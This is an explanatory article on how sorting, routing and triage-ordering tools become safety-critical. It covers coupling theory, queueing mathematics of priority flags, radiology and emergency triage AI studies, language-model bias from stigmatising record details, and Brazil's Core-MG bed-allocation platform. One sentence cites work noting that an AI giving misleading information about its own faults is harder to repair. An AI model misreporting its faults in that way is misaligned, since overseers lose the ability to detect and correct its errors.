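# When minor AI components become safety-critical: schedulers, queue managers, routers and triage-ordering tools

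## What an auxiliary component is and what coupling does to it

An auxiliary component supports a main task by sorting, scheduling, routing or summarising, and makes no final decision itself. Hospitals, emergency call centres and companies that run AI models all use such components. A scheduler sets the times at which jobs run, a queue manager holds requests until somebody can deal with them, and a router picks the service, person or model that receives each request. A triage-ordering tool sets the order in which staff see waiting cases, usually from a priority score, which is a number or class it assigns to each case. A doctor still makes the diagnosis, and a dispatcher still sends the ambulance. On its own, an auxiliary component looks harmless because one mistake usually causes a delay of a few minutes or a second phone call. Whether it stays harmless depends mostly on the systems and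 people around it.

Suppose a specialist clinic receives 400 referral letters a month from family doctors, and a tool sorts them into urgent and routine. Twenty of the letters describe urgent patients, and the tool labels one of those twenty as routine, which is a false negative. The clinic has spare appointments, so staff see urgent patients after two days and everyone else after a week, and the mislabelled patient loses five days. If a clinic with a three-month backlog used the same tool, the tool would still miss one urgent letter in twenty. But urgent patients there wait one week and routine patients wait thirteen, so the mislabelled patient would lose twelve weeks, which is far too long for some cancers.

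In the second clinic the tool is safety-critical, a term for any part whose failure can lead to death, injury or comparable harm in the system where people use it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies the term to whole engineered systems and also counts damage to property and the environment. Because the definition depends on the system where the tool is used, the same sorting program can be safety-critical in one building and only a convenience in another.

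The tool makes the same error in both clinics, so what goes wrong in the second needs a separate term. Engineers call it a hazard. In *Safety-III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) defines hazards as states of a system that can lead to losses. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by Roel Dobbe (2022), quotes a fuller definition from her earlier work, in which the state leads to an accident when it meets "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". In the backlogged clinic, the hazard is a seriously ill patient waiting in the routine queue, and the worst-case condition is an illness that moves fast. A wrong label or a lost letter can lead to that hazard. Nobody can promise a tool that never errs, but a clinic can reduce the hazard without changing the tool, either by capping the routine wait at four weeks or by paying a nurse to reread the routine pile.

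### Perrow's two dimensions

Coupling is the dependence of one part on another. It is tight when there is little time or slack and few substitutes if the other part fails. A train connection that leaves four minutes after a passenger's first train arrives is tightly coupled to that train. The coupling would be loose if the connection left an hour after the first train arrived, or if another train followed the connection soon after.

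The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, compares technologies on two dimensions. One is coupling, and the other is how parts interact. Interactions are linear when parts affect each other in the expected order. For example, when one person washes dishes and another dries them, if the washing stops, the person drying runs out of plates and can see why. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other outside that order, often out of sight. For example, if a kettle and an oven share a fuse, switching on the kettle can blow the fuse and ruin a cake in the oven, even though no recipe connects the two.

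A system can be high on one dimension and low on the other. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, describes a dam as linear but tightly coupled, because engineers can understand the failure of one part but may be unable to isolate it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and the administration can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and staff would have handled any one of the four easily. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Other researchers dispute Perrow's bleak conclusion about such systems, but the two dimensions are useful either way.

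One of the traits he lists bears directly on supporting software. Loosely coupled systems often have buffers and substitutes by luck, while tightly coupled systems have only those that somebody designed in. In a clinic with spare appointments, a receptionist may happen to find a free slot on Thursday, and that slot acts as a buffer. A backlogged clinic has no free slots to find, so its only safeguards are the ones somebody planned.

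Coupling can also change while the components stay the same. By Perrow's account, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) similarly notes that ample space between aircraft gives controllers time to correct their mistakes. Coupling can also tighten. If a clinic's backlog grows from one week to thirteen over a bad winter, its sorting tool becomes safety-critical even though nobody has updated it. Complex interactions can also develop without any change to the tool. If managers planned next month's urgent appointments from the tool's count of urgent letters, each urgent letter the tool missed would also remove an appointment that another urgent patient needs.

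Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied both dimensions to AI. They judged the AI of the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. Developers now routinely build such chains, so the judgement is out of date. Their suggestion for loosening the coupling is less dated. Where a language model can operate a car's controls, they would add a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation, so that a person can stop a wrong command. They argue from analogy and illustrative cases, and do not measure how much a confirmation step helps.

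### Why a safe part is not enough

Leveson's best-known claim is that safety is a property of a system and not of its parts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a sorting tool by itself. Dulac and colleagues explain the claim with a valve. An engineer can examine a single valve and establish its reliability, meaning the probability that it does what its specification requires, but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what the valve is connected to and what else is happening in the plant. Leveson also gives the example of a gun, which is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, but unsafe when fired in a crowded shopping mall, even though its reliability hasn't changed.

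Accidents can happen even when every part works. Dulac and colleagues recount that NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because the landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, which is what its engineers had been told to expect, and shut the engines down early. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had failed to account for how the two would interact. Further tests of either part alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

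In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applies this view to AI. He argues that design choices about the model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, and that developers should look for hazards in the whole arrangement of software, users and institutions. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the same argument against the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that defines the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He thinks this definition confuses safety with the reliability of a model. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet airlines use them safely because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. Face recognition, by contrast, can do grave harm when malicious people use it, because it is accurate.

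His objection applies more strongly to auxiliary components than to chatbots. A reader can often recognise a chatbot's harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon, from the text alone. Whether it is dangerous to mark a referral letter "routine" or to place a patient fourth in a queue depends on the patient and the backlog, so no filter could pick out the dangerous labels without knowing something about both.

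The claim is easy to overstate, though. Within one clinic, a tool that misses one urgent letter in forty delays half as many patients as a tool that misses one in twenty. Leveson herself wants hospitals to control how laboratories test samples as well as how the findings reach doctors. Dobbe bases his case for applying this approach to AI on accident histories and lessons from older automation, and does not compare AI systems built with and without it.

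### Four questions about a supporting part

Perrow's dimensions and Leveson's claim together suggest four questions to ask about any auxiliary component: what depends on its output, how much slack there is, whether anyone would notice a failure, and whether a substitute exists. Dependence, slack and substitutes are aspects of coupling. Failures are hardest to notice where interactions are complex, because their effects appear far from the cause.

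| Question | Clinic with spare appointments | Clinic with a three-month backlog |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on the output? | Five days of waiting | Twelve weeks of waiting |
| How much slack is there? | Free appointments most days | None; an extra urgent patient displaces somebody else |
| Would anyone notice a failure? | The specialist, at the first visit a week later | Perhaps nobody for thirteen weeks, unless the patient gets worse and calls |
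| Does a substitute exist? | Yes; staff can see patients in order of arrival | Only if staff have time to read 400 letters a month |
| Urgent letters missed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

The last row is a poor guide to how much delay the tool causes. With one miss a month in each clinic, the tool adds five days of waiting a month in the first and 84 in the second. Halving the error rate in the second clinic alone would reduce its figure to 42 days, still more than eight times the first clinic's. Each mislabelled patient stays in the backlogged queue for about three months, so about three of them are in it at any time, with nothing to identify them.

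The row on substitutes counts both for and against relying on the tool. If the backlogged clinic saw patients in order of arrival, all twenty urgent patients would wait about three months. The tool spares nineteen of them that wait, which is a good reason to use it but also means the clinic can no longer do without it when it breaks.

Hospitals have met a version of this problem with ordinary software. In *Safeware*, Wears and Leveson retell a case from a large hospital. One Friday night, a nurse told the pharmacy that nobody had ordered the drugs just delivered for a patient. They matched the newly printed medication record but not the previous day's. Similar reports then came in from all areas of the hospital. Earlier that day, the software had detected a database fault, and after a failed repair the technicians had reloaded part of the data from a backup tape. The system then appeared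 to work, but the reload was incomplete in ways the operators could not see. Staff called back every drug cart and rebuilt the deliveries by hand from the previous day's printouts and the handwritten orders in patients' charts, which kept the hospital going for the next 24 hours. As far as anyone knows, no patient was seriously harmed.

The pharmacy computer produced what was in effect a packing list and made no medical decisions. But wards throughout the hospital depended on that list, and the program could not detect the damage to its own data. Patients were protected because a nurse checked and a paper record still existed. Wears and Leveson add that recovery would have been much harder if the hospital had also moved ordering and dispensing into the same system. They also write that many health-care systems began as business software for recording transactions, or as research prototypes,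 and slowly became systems on which care depends, without the design and maintenance methods that other industries use for safety-critical software.

The best-documented harms from supporting software come from ordinary programs, and there is less direct evidence about AI tools. In an April 2025 report that MIT summarises, Leveson and Stephen Powell link patient deaths partly to usability flaws in a commercial electronic health record that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had begun to introduce. Several of Dobbe's examples concern automation that acts directly, such as a car's autopilot. His nearest case to an auxiliary component is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families fell deep into debt, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe gives AI a central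 part in these harms, but people and rules turned the scores into accusations, and he does not separate their contribution from the AI's.

Claims about AI sorting tools therefore often rest on analogy with older software. The analogy works well for dependence, slack and substitutes. A bad packing list leaves a ward without the right drugs whether a database or a language model produced it. The analogy works less well for noticing errors. The nurse could see that there was no order for the drugs on the cart, but when a model misjudges a referral letter, the wrong label looks like all the others. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) makes the related point that an AI that gives misleading information about its own faults is harder to repair than one that reports only that it has malfunctioned.

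## How reordering a queue lengthens some waits

In the clinic with a three-month backlog, a wrong label delayed a patient by twelve weeks because the routine queue was already long. Sorting makes that queue even slower, because each case the tool moves forward delays the cases it passes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of this effect from how fast cases arrive, how fast staff deal with them, and what share the tool flags as urgent. The result is the same whether a nurse, a fixed rule or an AI model does the flagging.

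### Why waits climb near full capacity

A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, might read an average of six scans an hour. If a scan arrived exactly every twelve minutes and took exactly ten to read, no scan would ever wait. But real scans arrive irregularly. If three arrive at 10:00 and the next at 10:40, and each takes ten minutes to read, the third waits 20 minutes and the radiologist is idle from 10:30 to 10:40. The radiologist can't use that idle time to read scans that haven't arrived yet.

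How much this matters depends on utilisation (ρ), the share of a service's capacity in use. It equals λ/μ, where λ is the rate at which scans arrive and μ is the rate at which the radiologist can read them. If the radiologist can read 6 scans an hour and 5 arrive, ρ is 83%. The radiologist can then clear one scan of backlog an hour, so a backlog of six takes about six hours to clear. If 5.7 arrive an hour, ρ is 95% and the same backlog takes about twenty hours, by which time another cluster of scans has usually arrived.

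In the standard model, scans arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution, so short readings are common and long ones are rare. The mean wait before a reading starts is then λ/(μ(μ − λ)), where λ is the arrival rate and μ is the reading rate.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
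| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes |
| 5.88 | 98% | 490 minutes |

Increasing arrivals from 3 to 4.8 scans an hour raises the workload by 60% and adds 30 minutes of waiting, while increasing them from 5.4 to 5.7 adds 100 minutes of waiting for only about one extra scan every three hours.

The figures are averages over a long, steady run. A real department can catch up on a quiet night or call in a second radiologist, so it seldom settles into an eight-hour wait. But a department that runs close to its limit has little spare capacity to handle a slightly busier day.

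### What a flag does to the other cases

Suppose an AI tool examines each scan on arrival and flags 20% as urgent. The radiologist reads the flagged scans first, in order of arrival, and always finishes the current scan before starting another. Mathematicians call this a single-server priority queue.

Any new scan may have to wait for the reading in progress. The radiologist is busy for a fraction λ/μ of the time. A reading in progress needs another 1/μ hours on average, because under an exponential distribution the time already spent gives no clue to the time left. Averaged over busy and idle moments, this part of the wait is

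W0 = λ/μ²

A flagged scan waits for that reading and for the flagged scans ahead of it. If flagged scans arrive at a rate λ1 and wait W1 on average, then about λ1W1 of them are in the queue at a typical moment, and reading them takes λ1W1/μ hours. Write ρ1 for λ1/μ, the share of the radiologist's capacity that flagged scans take up. Then W1 = W0 + ρ1W1, which gives

W1 = W0/(1 − ρ1)

An unflagged scan waits for the reading in progress and for everything already in the queue. It also waits for every flagged scan that arrives during its own wait, which adds ρ1W2. So W2 = W0 + ρ1W1 + (ρ − ρ1)W2 + ρ1W2, and this simplifies to

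W2 = W0/((1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ))

The term 1 − ρ, which makes waits rise sharply near full capacity, appears only in the formula for unflagged scans. Crowding therefore barely delays flagged scans, and nearly all of the added delay falls on unflagged ones.

| | 5 arrivals an hour | 5.7 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait, unsorted | 50 minutes | 190 minutes |
| Mean wait, flagged | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
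| Mean wait, unflagged | 60 minutes | 235 minutes |
| Loss to a missed urgent case, compared with no tool | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Loss to a missed urgent case, compared with a correct flag | 50 minutes | 223 minutes |

The tool adds no capacity, so the average wait in the first setting is still 50 minutes, with a fifth of the scans waiting 10 minutes and the rest waiting 60. An urgent scan that the classifier misses waits with the unflagged ones. With the same classifier, it waits 10 minutes longer than it would in an unsorted queue in the first setting and 45 minutes longer in the second. Unflagged scans wait 1/(1 − ρ1) times as long as they would in an unsorted queue, which is 20% longer in the first setting and 23% longer in the second. Because these proportions are so close, the difference in minutes comes almost entirely from how long scans waited before the tool was installed.

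False alarms also make missed cases wait longer. If the tool flagged 40% of scans instead of 20%, at 5.7 arrivals an hour, flagged scans would wait 15 minutes instead of 12, so the people who read them would notice little wrong. Unflagged scans would wait 306 minutes instead of 235, and a missed urgent case would wait nearly two hours longer than if scans were read in order of arrival. When a hospital sets its tool to flag more scans so that it misses fewer urgent ones, the urgent scans it still misses wait longer.

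### Radiology worklists in simulation

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, have built models of this kind to estimate how much waiting time AI triage devices save. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models a device that searches scans for one disease. It assumes that the radiologist interrupts a reading as soon as a flagged scan arrives, which makes the gains slightly larger than in the formulas above. One scan in ten shows the disease, the device catches 95% of those and wrongly flags about 12% of the rest, and readings take ten minutes on average. At 30% utilisation, the device saves the average diseased patient about 2 minutes. At 80%, it saves 36 of the 40 minutes the patient would otherwise wait. The saving is smaller with two radiologists on duty because the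 queue is shorter.

The average wait for diseased patients includes those whom the device misses. Thompson and colleagues calculate it as Se·W1 + (1 − Se)·W2, where Se is the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients whom the device flags), W1 is the average wait for flagged diseased patients, and W2 is the average wait for missed ones. In their busy setting, a missed patient waits about 50 minutes, ten minutes longer than without the device, but the device misses only one diseased patient in twenty, so the extra wait adds little to the average.

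A tool can easily improve that average. Combining their formula with W1 and W2 shows that urgent patients wait less on average whenever the tool's sensitivity is higher than the share of all scans it flags, which is the sensitivity that random flagging would achieve. A tool that flags 20% of scans would shorten the average urgent wait with a sensitivity of 21%, while missing almost four in five urgent cases.

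Missed cases also make up a larger share of the average urgent wait as the department gets busier. In the worked example, with a sensitivity of 90%, urgent scans wait an average of 15 minutes at 5 arrivals an hour, and the tenth that the tool misses account for 6 of those minutes. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, the average is 34 minutes, and the missed scans account for 23 of them.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, looked at both the average and the longest turnaround times, from the taking of the X-ray to the finished report. They measured how 1,408 chest X-rays arrived and left the worklist at a university hospital in Hamburg over two weeks, including the differences between day and night. Then they simulated 11,000 days, or about a million X-rays. They used an AI classifier to look for eight findings,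 which radiologists had ranked by urgency. The most urgent was pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung.

| X-rays showing a pneumothorax | Mean turnaround (minutes) | Longest turnaround (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Read in order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| Sorted by AI | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Sorted by AI, set to miss fewer cases | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| Sorted by AI, with a limit on waiting | 38.5 | 979 |
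| Sorted by a perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

Sorting cut the mean turnaround by more than half but added almost five hours to the longest. The perfect classifier reduced both, so the longer maximum came from classification errors, chiefly missed cases. At the ordinary setting, the classifier missed 18% of pneumothoraces. When Baltruschat and colleagues tried a setting that missed only 5%, the longest turnaround went up. False alarms for pneumothorax rose from 5% to 20% of the X-rays without one, and the classifier also raised more alarms for the other seven findings, so a missed case had more X-rays ahead of it.

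A limit on waiting worked better. Once an X-ray had waited for a set time, the program moved it to the front, whatever the classifier had found. This shortened the longest turnaround by 199 minutes and added 3 minutes to the mean. The longest turnaround was still 89 minutes longer than with the unsorted list.

A maximum reflects only the longest wait among tens of thousands of patients. The mean turnaround of normal X-rays, which rose from 80 to 114 minutes, is a better guide to an ordinary missed case. A missed pneumothorax with no other finding to move it forward would wait about as long as a normal X-ray, so it would typically be delayed by over half an hour. Such delays could be more frequent in practice than in the simulation, because Baltruschat and colleagues trained most of the classifier on outpatients and expected it to do worse on the hospital's own patients, who were mostly inpatients.

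An accurate triage device can still delay urgent patients if it was not built to detect their disease. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, count more than 87 FDA-cleared AI triage devices, most of which detect a single condition. They simulated a department that receives stroke patients with a blocked artery in the brain, subdural bleeding or subarachnoid bleeding. One device flagged blocked arteries and another flagged subdural bleeding, both with the average accuracy of cleared devices. No device flagged subarachnoid bleeding, though the researchers ranked it as more urgent than subdural bleeding.

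Patients with the two targeted conditions waited less than in an unsorted queue, but those with subarachnoid bleeding, which was not targeted, waited longer. The effect on them was the same as if the department had used a device for their condition with a sensitivity of zero. Ranking the flagged scans among themselves made almost no difference to these patients, since their scans came after all the flagged ones either way. Their waits shortened only when the researchers made the subdural device less accurate. That device examined the same type of scan, so its false alarms moved some subarachnoid patients forward.

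In a simpler version with one device, which looked for blocked arteries, patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the device raised false alarms on about a fifth of the other scans it examined. At that rate, waits for patients with subdural bleeding grew by less than 15 minutes. With more false alarms, the increase reached about 50 minutes, and patients with blocked arteries saved less time too. A manufacturer who tested the device only on patients with blocked arteries would have seen their time savings shrink but missed the longer waits for patients with subdural bleeding.

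Mastrianni and colleagues chose the urgency ranking for demonstration and had no hospital data to confirm the result for several devices at once. Manufacturers also report accuracy for bleeding in the brain as a whole, so a device that detects subdural but not subarachnoid bleeding is partly hypothetical. Reordering can lengthen some urgent patients' waits even without such a device, because every department has urgent conditions that its devices don't detect.

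### Radiology tools in working hospitals

In simulations, radiologists always read the flagged scan first, but in practice they may be on the phone, already know which patient is sick, or distrust the flags. Results from working hospitals are correspondingly mixed.

In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Cody Savage and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a commercial tool that flags bleeding inside the skull. The sample was nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. They found that reports on scans with bleeding took 147.1 minutes on average without the tool and 149.9 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study was prospective, meaning the researchers planned it before collecting the data,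 which makes it harder to dismiss than most studies with favourable results.

A more recent deployment did better. *AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of over 20,000 emergency visits at the University of Washington, where the time to a finished report fell from 214 to 201 minutes after the hospital began using AI triage for the same kind of bleeding. The tool missed about one in five cases (its sensitivity was 79.3%). Yesil also credits the AI with getting patients with flagged scans to a hospital bed sooner, in a median of 423.5 minutes compared with 523 for the others. That comparison is weak, because patients who are bleeding into the brain would get a bed sooner even without the software.

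A saving of 13 minutes out of 214 is much smaller than the 36 out of 40 that the FDA model gives for a busy department. Most of the 214 minutes may go to steps that reordering the queue can't shorten. If so, patients the tool misses also lose less time than in the models, because their delays come from the same queue.

Developers are also extending the method to earlier queues. According to DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases*, a Stanford team used nearly 314,000 emergency visits from 2020 to 2024 to train a model that predicts, when a doctor orders a CT scan, whether the scan will show something that needs action. In simulation, sorting the scanner queue by this prediction shortened waits for patients with such findings. If this model and the tool that orders the reading queue both ranked a patient too low, that patient would wait longer for the scan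 and then for the reading.

### Triage in emergency departments

Nurses already sort patients in emergency departments, so an AI triage tool should be compared with a nurse, who also makes mistakes, though of a different kind. In the US, these nurses mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale.

In the largest recent deployment study, published in *NEJM AI*, Taylor and colleagues examined three hospitals that gave triage nurses an AI tool that suggests a triage level but leaves the decision to the nurse. Cheng (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* that nurses with the tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and that patients moved through the department faster. Across 174,648 visits, according to the medical website iatroX, the share of critical patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8%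 to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

So nurses missed 169 of every 1,000 critical patients with the tool and 212 without it. That is a real improvement if the tool caused it, but the study found an association, which new staff or a quieter season could also produce. Commercial interests are also involved. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a related economic evaluation that Taylor co-wrote, lists three of the team as affiliated with the company Danaher Diagnostics.

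The faster median also needs careful interpretation. Reordering alone cannot reduce the average wait, but it can reduce the median if many patients wait a few minutes less and a small number wait much longer. A hospital would have to measure the waits of the 169 separately to know how they fared.

Most of the evidence in the field is about prediction. In a systematic review for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) found 27 comparative studies of AI and other digital triage from 2010 to 2025. They could pool four that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, and got an AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

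An AUC is of limited use for calculating waits. The queueing formulas require the number of patients the tool flags and the number of urgent patients it misses at the hospital's actual cut-off, and two tools with the same AUC can differ in both. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, but they assumed the cut-offs in their model. They conclude that AI has not been proven to improve patient outcomes.

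The formulas also treat every urgent patient as equally likely to be missed. An experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas suggests this is not true of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the team used real records from two academic hospitals to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, though only one of each pair later got much worse. Three open-source models then chose whom to treat first. Given plain clinical facts, all three picked the right patient well above chance.

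*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which researchers added a detail to a patient's record and checked whether the models changed their choice of who should go first. The test covered 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. A note that the patient often came to the emergency department turned the models away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Wording mattered even when the underlying facts were similar. Calling someone an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" turned the models away less often than counting 17 visits in the past year. Across such pairs, the harsher wording did so more often by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

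*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews the decisions of leading models as well as the open-source ones in Dallas. In Jarrett's experiment, race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. That seems to conflict with a Mount Sinai test, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in which nine language models made 1.7 million recommendations and sometimes changed a patient's triage priority because of social or demographic facts. The results differ in what they measure, because the Mount Sinai researchers held the clinical details constant and counted any change as a sign of bias, while Jarrett's team knew which patient had later deteriorated and could count the changes that would have hurt somebody.

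Jarrett's models compared two patients at a time rather than managing a waiting room, and the size of the effect varied considerably between models. A wrong choice in a pair moves the sicker patient back one place, whereas losing a flag in the busier queue of the worked example would add 223 minutes to the patient's wait. The same patients would also tend to lose the flag again, because their record of frequent visits carries over to the next visit and gets longer each time.

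### Whether the lost minutes kill

A longer wait matters only if it harms the patient. The research on this harm comes from crowded hospitals and does not concern AI, so it applies to sorting tools only to the extent that a delay causes the same harm whatever its source. Jones and colleagues (2022) linked delays in emergency admission in England to higher mortality over the following 30 days. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* followed 6,170 patients aged 60 or over. Those who waited more than four hours in the emergency department before moving to a ward had 44% higher 30-day mortality, after adjustment for age, sex, mental state, other illnesses, mobility and the time to surgery. The same paper cites a national study by Patel and colleagues of 178,757 patients, in which the odds of death within 30 days rose by 4% for each 5% increase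 in the number of patients who overstayed the department's time limit that month.

Studies of intensive care mostly found the same pattern. *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, a systematic review, found 33 studies that compared death rates directly. Mortality was significantly higher among patients whose admission was delayed in 22 of these studies, and the other 11 found no significant difference.

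Nobody can assign patients to long waits at random, so all of this evidence is observational. *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* collected twelve studies of emergency patients waiting for a bed, only one of which was prospective. Patients who wait a long time differ from those who do not, and this can bias the results in either direction. In *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, a prospective study, patients with shorter stays in the emergency department were more likely to die, presumably because staff hurried the sickest ones through. This association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' vital signs on arrival. In the same study, the delay before a doctor first saw the patient did not predict death.

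In *Delayed intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, a study of almost 2,000 patients, those who got a bed within four hours were sicker than the rest but died less often. This makes the difference in deaths harder to attribute to severity of illness. The difference persisted when the researchers compared matched patients, although sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was still more common in one group than the other.

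Nearly all of these studies measure hours spent waiting for a bed, the kind of queue that the Core-MG system in Minas Gerais, Brazil, sorts by priority score. The studies give little reason to think that ten more minutes in a reading queue would kill an average patient. The extra five hours in Hamburg's worst case are closer to the delays they measured.

Stroke is an exception because even short delays in treatment can leave patients more disabled. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding from a meta-analysis by Saver and colleagues (2016) that, for every 15 minutes sooner treatment starts, about 4 in 100 stroke patients end up with less disability. If the effect is proportional and a late reading delays treatment by the same amount, a 10-minute delay leaves between 2 and 3 in 100 missed patients more disabled, and a 45-minute delay does the same to about 12 in 100.

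The same calculation applies to the gains. Suppose a tool catches nine urgent cases in ten. At 5 arrivals an hour, those nine patients each save 40 minutes and the tenth waits 10 minutes longer. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, the nine each save almost three hours and the tenth waits 45 minutes longer. At both arrival rates, the nine together save 36 minutes for every minute the tenth loses.

When an illness has a deadline, the share of patients who miss it is a better measure than minutes waited, and the tool does better on that measure too. Suppose urgent patients must have their scans read within three hours. In the same model, at 5.7 arrivals an hour, about 39% of them would wait too long in an unsorted queue. With the tool, at most one in ten would, because flagged patients practically never wait that long. A crowded department that reads scans in order of arrival would be wrong to refuse such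 a tool because of the patients it misses.

The case is much less one-sided where a competent person already sorts the queue. The tool's benefit is then the difference between two error rates, such as the 43 extra patients per 1,000 in Taylor's study, and the tool misses some patients whom a nurse would have caught. A lower total of missed patients can hide these new misses, and can also hide whether they fall mostly on patients with a psychiatric history or a long medical record.

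## Bed allocation by priority score in Minas Gerais

On 19 May 2026, the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais changed the software it uses to find hospital beds for patients in the public health system. The new platform, Core-MG, ranks waiting patients by priority. Within six weeks, the state had reported a 36% fall in deaths, and the family of a 32-year-old woman had blamed the platform for her death.

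When a small hospital cannot treat a patient, it asks the state to find a bed elsewhere. Brazilians call this matching "regulation" and the physicians who do it regulating doctors. Hospitals made more than 1.3 million admission requests in 2023 and 79,143 requests for intensive care, according to *Central que salva vidas*, an article from the state government's news agency, Agência Minas. From 2006 until May 2026, regulating doctors at 13 regional centres handled these requests through a system called SUSfácil. The state then replaced the software and, at the same time, moved the work to a single centre in its capital, Belo Horizonte, so it is hard to tell which change caused any effect.

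### From request to bed

Two announcements from June 2026, Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos* and *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, describe how a request moves through Core-MG. Staff at the patient's hospital fill in mandatory fields about the patient's condition and can attach test results. The software uses these entries to generate priority indicators and make a first classification. A regulating doctor then reassesses the case, considering how severe it is, what care the patient needs and which suitable beds are free. To help find a bed, the software cross-checks hospital data for vacancies. Finally, a doctor at the receiving hospital reviews the file and decides whether to accept the patient.

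By this description, Core-MG is an auxiliary component because doctors make both final decisions, but they base those decisions on data that other people entered. Poliana Cardoso Lopes, the state's deputy health secretary, stressed that the state can transfer patients according to need only if hospitals fill in the fields well. She also said that the platform updates its map of beds three times a day, so a bed that appears free may have been occupied for hours.

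The regulating doctor's reassessment is the main protection against a wrong score, but its value depends on how much time the doctor has for each case. In January 2026 Agência Minas advertised for regulating doctors to work 24 hours a week. If each review took five minutes, the state would need about 110 of these doctors to handle 4,500 requests a day, its figure for the first month, or about 60 to handle the 2,500 a day it reports for SUSfácil. With fewer doctors, reviews would have to be shorter, and more patients would probably keep the class the software first gave them.

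### Which steps use AI

Well before the launch, the state health department, SES-MG, asked innovators how to automate regulation by adding AI, machine learning and priority protocols to SUSfácil. The question appeared in *Conheças os desafios de inovação do SUS-MG* (2024), the department's list of problems for them to solve.

In October 2025 the state health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, described a planned platform named Regulação 4.0, which apparently became Core-MG. He expected AI to filter and match data faster in the search for a suitable bed, according to Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*. The project was still collecting its technical requirements seven months before the launch.

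By March 2026, the planned role of AI included triage. Baccheretti assured journalists that "artificial intelligence does not replace the doctor", according to Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*. He described it as a way to organise information so that doctors could decide faster and recognise serious cases sooner.

The technical documents describe a smaller role for AI. FUNPEC's *Requisitos técnicos para cotação e contratação* (2025), a specification from the research foundation that hires contractors for the state's regulation project, lists triage and prioritisation among the emergency module's functions. It mentions AI only for analysing data to support scientific publications. In LAIS/UFRN's *Edital Nº 016/2024* (2025), the university laboratory that the state chose as its partner calls for researchers whose tasks include proposing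 and validating new algorithms. The state's two June announcements cover priority indicators and automated matching but don't mention AI.

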